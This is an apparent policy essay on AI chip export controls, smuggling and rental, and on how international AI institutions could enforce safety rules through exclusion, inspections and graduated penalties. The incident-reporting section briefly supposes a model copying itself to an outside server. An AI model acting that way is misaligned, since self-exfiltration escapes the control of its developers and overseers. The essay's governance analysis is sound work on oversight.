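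### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips that the US government does not want them to have. Some are smuggled into China. Chinese developers rent others over the internet from data centres outside China, which the rules long allowed.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that computing power installed in the United States will be six times the total available to Chinese firms in 2027. The ratio would be twelve if Washington stopped chip smuggling, enforced limits on remote rental, and withdrew the licences under which Nvidia sells its H200 chip to China. If the American total is about the same in both cases, smuggled, rented and licensed American chips would supply around half of China's computing power. This is a forecast, and nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the main public data on who holds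 the world's AI chips, leaves them out of its Chinese totals.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict the rentals. Its export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s, or about 1% of Horinger. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

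The same rule also contains an ordinary threat of punishment. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and named import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations as possible penalties. A week after issuing the rule, the department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The controls therefore deny a capability to Chinese developers whatever they do, but punish intermediaries for conduct they could stop.

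### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others in the industry argue that tighter controls would only end China's dependence on American technology sooner. Anthropic and other supporters of controls reply that AI systems may soon do much of the work of building their successors, so a lead in computing power matters most in the next few years.

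The table gives Rhodium Group's projections of the American total in 2030 as a multiple of the Chinese total. Under looser controls, Chinese firms could rent American chips through large US cloud companies.

| | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Within each column, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if Huang is right that strict controls turn slow growth into fast growth, the comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, and the lead in 2030 is fivefold in both. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027, which may be worth having if the supporters of controls are right about the next few years, and worth little otherwise.

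Somala and Bye's work suggests that China would struggle to achieve fast growth whatever Washington does, because it still lacks the machines. That favours controls, at least until about 2030. Based on Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of fragmentation, one would still expect China to push for independence, and it has been doing so. No one can observe how hard it would have pushed if American chips had stayed freely available. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither course, while Beijing continues towards self-reliance.

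The controls seem to have held back Chinese models less than Chinese hardware. With several times less computing power than the United States, China still produced the open-weight model that was 93 days behind the leaders. Efficient engineering, rented American chips and copying from American models could all have contributed, but public evidence does not show how much each did. A developer short of chips can also train one good model and then struggle to run experiments or serve many customers, which a benchmark score would not show. Chinese laboratories might have caught up or taken the lead without the controls, but there is no comparison case to test this.

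### Have excluded developers become more secretive?

Chinese laboratories' record on publication is evidence against the idea that exclusion drives researchers into hiding. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight models of recent years. Those released between May 2024 and August 2026, while the chip controls were in force, include eleven from Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and only two American models. American developers, who were not cut off from chips, mostly kept their best models closed. Mozilla found that the top four models in September 2026 were all closed and the next four were all open.

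Exclusion may even have encouraged some of this openness. A laboratory without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let others run its model on their own chips, and customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company may be willing to download its model. But these motives are commercial and could change.

There are signs that Chinese developers are becoming less willing to share the weights of their best models. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Six weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. But one closed model is not enough to establish a trend, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, also in November. If more models do close, US policy may not be the reason. The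 controls had been in place for four years by then, and a company that thinks its model can compete with the best has reason to charge for it.

Open weights make it much easier for outsiders to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI could compare Chinese open-weight models with the leading models without depending on a Chinese company for access, and an outside laboratory can repeat the tests for as long as it likes. If the strongest Chinese models are no longer released openly, testers will need accounts, and a developer can refuse an account or change the model behind it. But weights do not include the developer's training data or the results of its own safety tests, so outsiders can learn what a model does more easily than how it was made or what worried its developer.

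Exclusion does seem to have produced concealment in the supply of forbidden chips and model outputs. A laboratory has good reason not to say that it trained on smuggled chips or on Claude's answers. Cottier and Bye had to count cooling towers to estimate Horinger's capacity, but this doesn't prove unusual secrecy, because analysts use similar methods on American data centres. Operators of China's supercomputers hid the performance of whole machines, whereas AI developers publish their models and say less about the chips and data used to train them.

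### Who has enough to lose

Individuals are the hardest to deter. They may gain little from a violation, but they also lose little from a ban, because they can open another account or switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. A ban deters people who value a long-standing account or need the newest model for honest work, but it has the least effect on its main targets, who plan to misuse the service and may prefer a model that no one monitors.

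Start-ups have more at stake than individuals. If a small company loses access to the model its product is built on, it must rebuild and retest the product on another and explain the change to customers. It is also easier to identify if it tries to return, because it has a registered name, a bank account and owners. Rules about conduct should therefore restrain most start-ups, but a rule about ownership can't, because it excludes a start-up with a Chinese parent however the start-up behaves.

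Among large laboratories, the American ones would suffer most from a cutoff. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from a few cloud companies. It estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A laboratory that these firms refused to serve could hardly find enough chips elsewhere. But the suppliers would lose one of their biggest customers, and Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic, so a threat from the suppliers alone is not very credible. A threat from the US government is credible, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Chinese laboratories would lose less because they have already lost lawful access to Claude and to the best chips. A further ban would take away only what they get by renting or evasion.

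China has accepted the harm from the controls and is building its own industry. The governments of Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to give way, because data centres there need American chips and have no Chinese substitute of similar quality. They can also avoid the penalty by policing the companies on their territory. For the same reasons, exclusion may be most likely to deter data centre owners who rent to Chinese developers, provided they believe that Washington will act. Megaspeed's case did little to support that belief. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department held up the company's listing for months, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary, and went ahead only after a public scandal.

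## Could an international AI institution use exclusion to enforce its rules?

An international AI institution could probably use the threat of exclusion to restrain small states and perhaps some middle powers, but the threat would do little to restrain the United States or China. No such institution exists yet. Researchers have proposed several, but the proposals usually describe the benefits of membership in more detail than how a member could lose them.

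### What the proposals would withhold

The most familiar idea is a shared laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI", where governments pool computing power and researchers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, lists versions under several names, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. A country that broke the rules would lose its place in the laboratory. The laboratory could adopt the rule in CERN's founding convention that a member state that fails to fulfil its obligations "shall cease to be a member" if two thirds of all members vote for it. But an expelled country could buy or rent chips elsewhere, while physicists have no substitute for the Large Hadron Collider. The threat would be strong only if the laboratory had far more computing power than anyone else, or if its members also controlled the supply of chips.

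In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose removing the alternatives to their consortium by making it the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computation. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member governments would ban larger training runs at home and make cloud companies block them. They would also impose export controls on advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, aimed at non-members and "non-compliant signatory countries". The paper does not specify who would decide that a member was not complying, and includes no procedure for suspending, expelling or readmitting one.

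Most members of MAGIC would have little access to lose. For security reasons, Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few people to take part in the most advanced research. Other members would mainly receive results, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. Withholding these would be a poor penalty, because nobody can take back a published discovery, and few governments would want to deny patients a cure to punish their rulers. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a "compute bank" that members could use remotely. This would suit enforcement better, because the consortium could cut off or restore a member's access immediately.

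Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would enforce rules through trade restrictions instead of access to a laboratory. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn company secrets.

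A common weakness of sanctions is that each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade limits into domestic law before they can be certified. A country that kept trading with a violator would then risk its own certification. This could work well against a small economy, but if the violator were the United States, every other member would have to choose between its certificate and the American market, and many might give up the certificate. The import ban would also cover more and more goods as companies use AI to design products and write software, making it a heavier penalty but harder to administer.

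A fourth approach is to share the benefits of AI with countries that follow safety rules. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things leading countries could share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. They compare such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American civil nuclear programme of the 1950s.

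These benefits differ in how easily the provider can withdraw them. It can close an account on a hosted model within minutes and stop future payments, but it cannot recover money already spent or undo engineers' training, and it usually cannot take back chips. The benefits that do most for a country's development are therefore the least useful for enforcement. India, for example, kept the skills it had gained from Canadian reactors long after Canada ended its nuclear cooperation.

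### Enforcement clauses in the draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in monitored facilities. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

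If the council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring or restrictions, "require relinquishment of AI hardware", call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. The articles on disputes, amendments and withdrawal give the council no power to suspend or expel a member. The omission is probably deliberate, because the main aim is to stop dangerous training everywhere, and a country outside the agreement would be harder to monitor.

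Exclusion appears instead in the rules on hardware. Members may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published to accompany a book on the same subject, justifies this by "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", so the rule's main purpose is to keep the hardware from non-members. Scher and colleagues also present the right to own chips as a reason to join, and they would allow mechanisms in the chips that let the council "disable chips if compliance cannot be verified". That would be an unusually strong form of exclusion, because a member could lose the use of machines in its own buildings. Engineers would first have to make the mechanisms secure, and Scher and colleagues accept that current technology probably has flaws that owners could exploit.

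A member could try to escape punishment by leaving, as North Korea did when it left the IAEA. Under Article XV, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. These rules formally prevent a state from avoiding punishment by withdrawing, but a government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to follow them.

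Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for a similar agreement, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. He wants members to be able to react if an outsider starts catching up. A short notice period may also persuade more governments to join, since they give up less control over their own policy. But the other members would have less time to respond if one left to race ahead.

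The United States and China would also be hard to investigate under Scher and colleagues' draft. Inspections of suspected secret sites require consensus on the executive council, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, Scher and colleagues give both countries all the technical body's data and expect them to run their own intelligence operations. Each would probably learn something about the other's violations, but the institution could do little about them without the violator's consent.

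### What exists in late 2026

Public programmes already share computing power, but not to enforce international rules. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, offers computing time, data and models to researchers and teachers based in the United States. Europe's AI Factories, built around publicly funded supercomputers, serve start-ups, smaller companies and researchers in the EU and some partner countries. Users who break a provider's terms can lose access. Both programmes award computing time to projects for limited periods, so they can also exclude someone quietly by rejecting the next application.

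Countries may eventually share AI computing power internationally. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would be easy to make access to these pools conditional on following safety rules, and losing access would hurt the countries that needed it most.

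Governments have agreed to very few AI rules that an institution could punish a member for breaking. The OECD has counted more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, and most are non-binding, according to *global ai regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it exempts national security and specifies no sanctions for governments that fail to comply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*.

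The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is weaker still. It commits AI developers to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut their models down (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It sets no common limit on risk and no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks a means of enforcement. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gives Canada's list of six countries and ten companies, and notes that others can still sign. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

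Adding an exclusion clause to the Paris Call would achieve little, because signatories would lose almost nothing if they were excluded. The Paris Call promises a public collection of testing tools and results, which anyone could use, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Withholding those warnings from a violator could leave a dangerous system running and harm everyone.

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted companies held to account as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear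 energy. Xinhua's reports of the two speeches mention no penalty for states. The United States has so far preferred a different approach. In September, leading AI executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Three kinds of member

Suppose an institution offered members computing power, models and trade on good terms. In the simple model of deterrence, a member complies when its expected loss from exclusion exceeds its gain from a violation. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Membership is worth 100 to every member, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the gain from a violation is 15. Members differ only in their outside option, which is the value of what they could get if excluded.

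| Member | Outside option | Loss if excluded | Expected loss | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without its own compute | 20 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| Middle power with some compute | 65 | 35 | 17.5 | Yes, narrowly |
| Leading AI power | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | No |

The small state could still download an open-weight model after exclusion, but it would have to find someone willing to sell or rent it enough chips. A middle power already has data centres and perhaps a company training its own models, as France and Canada do. It would fall behind without the institution, but it would not start from nothing. The leading power already has most of what the institution offers and may be supplying much of it to the others.

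The threat of exclusion would not restrain the leading power even if detection were certain, since that power would lose only 5. Its gain from cheating is also probably larger than the small state's, because it is closest to building a system that would give it a decisive advantage. The threat therefore works best on the countries least able to train a dangerous model themselves. The threat could still be useful, since small states can host data centres for foreign developers. If those states fear exclusion, a company that wants to avoid its own country's rules has fewer places to go.

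The small state's dependence could quickly disappear if the leading powers compete for its support. Dennis and colleagues note that both the United States and China see sharing AI as a way to win partners. If a rival supplier raised the small state's outside option from 20 to 75, its expected loss would fall to 12.5 and the threat of exclusion would no longer deter it. An institution that includes only one of the two leading powers would have this weakness from the start.

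The middle power barely has reason to comply, and it stops if its outside option improves slightly or if it can hide well enough to bring the chance of detection below about 43%. An institution that lets such members build data centres may gradually lose its leverage over them, but if it stops them, it has to offer something in return. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can increase dependence if it forbids recipients to develop competing models or makes them use one company's cloud. Fear of such pressure could lead recipients to build alternatives.

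Something other than exclusion would have to restrain the leading power. With the numbers in the table, it complies only if it loses more than 25 from being caught, on top of the lost benefits. Finke thinks that, without hardware controls, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which would matter more if they still gained a lot from trade. A stronger reason may be fear that the other leading power would resume its own programme. Arms control relies on the same reciprocity between rivals, which works only if each can see what the other is doing.

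In principle, other countries could also threaten the leader. The United States depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for chips and the machines that make them. If all four countries refused to supply a violator, even the United States would do much worse outside the institution. But several rely on American military protection, so they would be reluctant to punish the United States. Miller's finding that sanctions deter countries dependent on the United States is little reason to think those countries could deter the United States.

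### Keeping inspectors in after benefits stop

The argument for separating inspection from benefits is that other members need to know what a violator is doing, most of all after they have punished it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrow much of their dispute system, allows this separation. Its members can "restrict or suspend" a state's rights until it takes the steps needed to comply. In 2021 they took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the treaty's organisation after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Syria remained bound by the treaty, including its rules on inspection.

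A government that no longer gains from membership may stop admitting inspectors, as Iran has. An AI institution could reduce that risk by letting a violator keep some benefits only while it allows inspections. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members may run large chip clusters only while inspectors can check how the clusters are used. A violator might lose new chips, money and its seat on committees but keep running its existing chips for hospitals, banks and other permitted uses as long as inspectors stayed. If it expelled them, it would lose the use of those chips too. This works only if the institution can switch off the chips or stop repairs and replacements, so the design again suits small states better than large ones.

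Incident reporting needs separate protection. Suppose a company discovers that its model has copied itself to an outside server. If reporting this could lead to its whole country losing access to chips, both the company and its government have a reason to stay silent. A promise not to punish prompt and honest reports would help. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme can usually avoid a penalty. A careless company might report every breach to escape punishment, so the promise should cover accidents but not deliberate violations, even if the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

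### Graduated penalties

The best-known evidence for starting with small penalties comes from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In long-lasting systems, people who broke the rules usually faced graduated penalties, which depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. In some Japanese villages, someone caught taking too much from the common land might pay the guards in cash and sake, while the village could shun a persistent offender and eventually banish them.

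Ostrom argued that most people in these communities were willing to follow the rules as long as others did. A small fine reminded the offender of the rule and reassured everyone else that someone was watching. A heavy fine for a first offence, perhaps by a farmer in a bad year, could cause resentment and make the offender less willing to cooperate. An AI institution might respond to a late report with a warning and extra inspections, and to repeated failures by halting new chip deliveries. It might withdraw most benefits only for serious or persistent violations. This would also preserve some leverage, because a member that has lost only part of its access still has more to lose.

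The irrigation comparison is optimistic, however, because a farmer who takes too much water does limited damage and will need water again next year, whereas one forbidden training run could produce a model that its owner can copy and keep for good. Small penalties would also fail to deter a large violation. If the small state in the table lost only a quarter of its benefits for a first offence, its expected loss would fall from 40 to 10, less than the gain of 15. The institution would therefore need the power to impose its heaviest penalty for a first offence on a short list of grave violations, such as a secret training run above the limit.

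Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft lists penalties of different severity but does not match them to particular violations. This gives the council flexibility in a fast-moving field, where a fixed list of penalties for each violation would soon be out of date. It also means that a government cannot know beforehand which penalty a violation would bring, and that the council may treat allies more gently than rivals.

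### Written conditions for return

Hungary's dispute with the EU suggests that written conditions for return let a willing government settle quickly but don't persuade an unwilling one. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies this idea to the most drastic penalties. A country that attacks another's AI facilities must state publicly what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. The draft sets no such conditions for ending the sanctions or hardware losses that the council may order under Article XI.

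One argument against written conditions is that a violator can meet their wording while ignoring their purpose. Finke discusses the related problem of deciding when a whole agreement can relax its limits. Conditions that are easy to verify tend to be poor measures of the real danger, and companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy them whatever their intent. A violator might, for instance, close the data centre named in the decision and continue in another. An independent judge can refuse to accept such compliance, as the European Commission did when it rejected Hungary's 2024 law on university boards.

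An institution could combine a fixed test with judgement by readmitting a violator only after it shuts down the forbidden project, admits inspectors, and goes a set number of months without another breach. The institution should also have to answer applications for readmission by a deadline, because members that want to keep a rival out could otherwise delay the decision, as CERN's members can with Russia.

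### Institutions and individuals

The institution could cut off a laboratory that breaks the rules but let its researchers keep access if they move to one that complies. Researchers would then have a reason to leave and could report violations more easily. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A blanket ban on a country's researchers would instead leave them dependent on the government that caused the problem.

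There are also reasons to punish some individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so a few people could carry the important knowledge from a banned laboratory to a new one. A company can also change its name, as Chinese organisations on the Entity List allegedly did. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires each government to penalise people who carry out forbidden research. Governments can punish people for what they personally did and still protect their colleagues, provided an independent body can check the evidence.

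Certifying whole countries has a similar problem, because a careful company in a badly regulated country would lose its markets along with the careless ones. Trager and colleagues chose to certify jurisdictions because governments make and enforce the laws, and a government that wants its companies to trade can change them. Letting a careful company trade after an outside inspection would be fairer and would keep it in contact with foreign regulators. It would also weaken the pressure on the government, because its best companies would no longer need the law to change.

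### Limits on the grounds for exclusion

A charter could allow exclusion only for violations of the AI rules. Members would then have less reason to fear losing their computing power over a quarrel about trade or territory, and less reason to build substitutes. Dennis and colleagues identify coercion as a risk of benefit sharing and think commitment and accountability mechanisms are needed. Trager and colleagues want decision-making rules that keep their proposed organisation from serving political ends outside its mandate.

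Such a charter could force members to keep sharing advanced technology with a government that had just invaded its neighbour. Many voters would find that intolerable, and ITER's critics already object to a milder case. A government might leave the institution rather than cooperate with an aggressor. One compromise is to let a large majority of members restrict joint projects and new benefits for a fixed period after a war of aggression, while safety inspections and incident reports continue. Members would at least know the rule in advance, which Russia did not in 2022.

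A charter also has limited power over the countries that supply the resources. If the institution rented American chips or ran on American models, a US sanctions order could cut off a member regardless of the charter. The NeurIPS conference similarly has to follow US sanctions law. Spreading computing power over several host countries would reduce that danger, but it would cost more and create more places where someone could steal a model.

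### Does continued contact reward violators?

Critics of continued contact can argue that a violator should not enjoy the company, knowledge and prestige of the institution whose rules it broke. This objection is strong for joint research and training, which should stop after a serious violation because they give the violator something it wants and may even help its forbidden project. The objection is much weaker for inspection, which is hardly a reward, since governments rarely want foreigners examining their data centres. Iran, for example, retaliated against its opponents by ending the additional inspections it had accepted.

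Exclusion is a weaker penalty if the institution leaves a benefit in place, such as permission to keep running existing chips, so that the inspectors can stay. Suppose a violator could keep benefits worth 10 more than its outside option. The small state's expected loss would fall from 40 to 35, so it would still comply. The middle power's would fall from 17.5 to 12.5, and it would violate. To deter it again, the institution would have to raise the chance of detection from 50% to more than 60%.

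The value of the trade depends on how much the inspectors can see. If they can check most of a country's large data centres, regular inspection may raise the chance of detection by more than those ten points, and it would also show what the violator does next. But the critics would be right if the violator can keep its important work away from inspectors, because it would then retain part of its benefits and give little in return.
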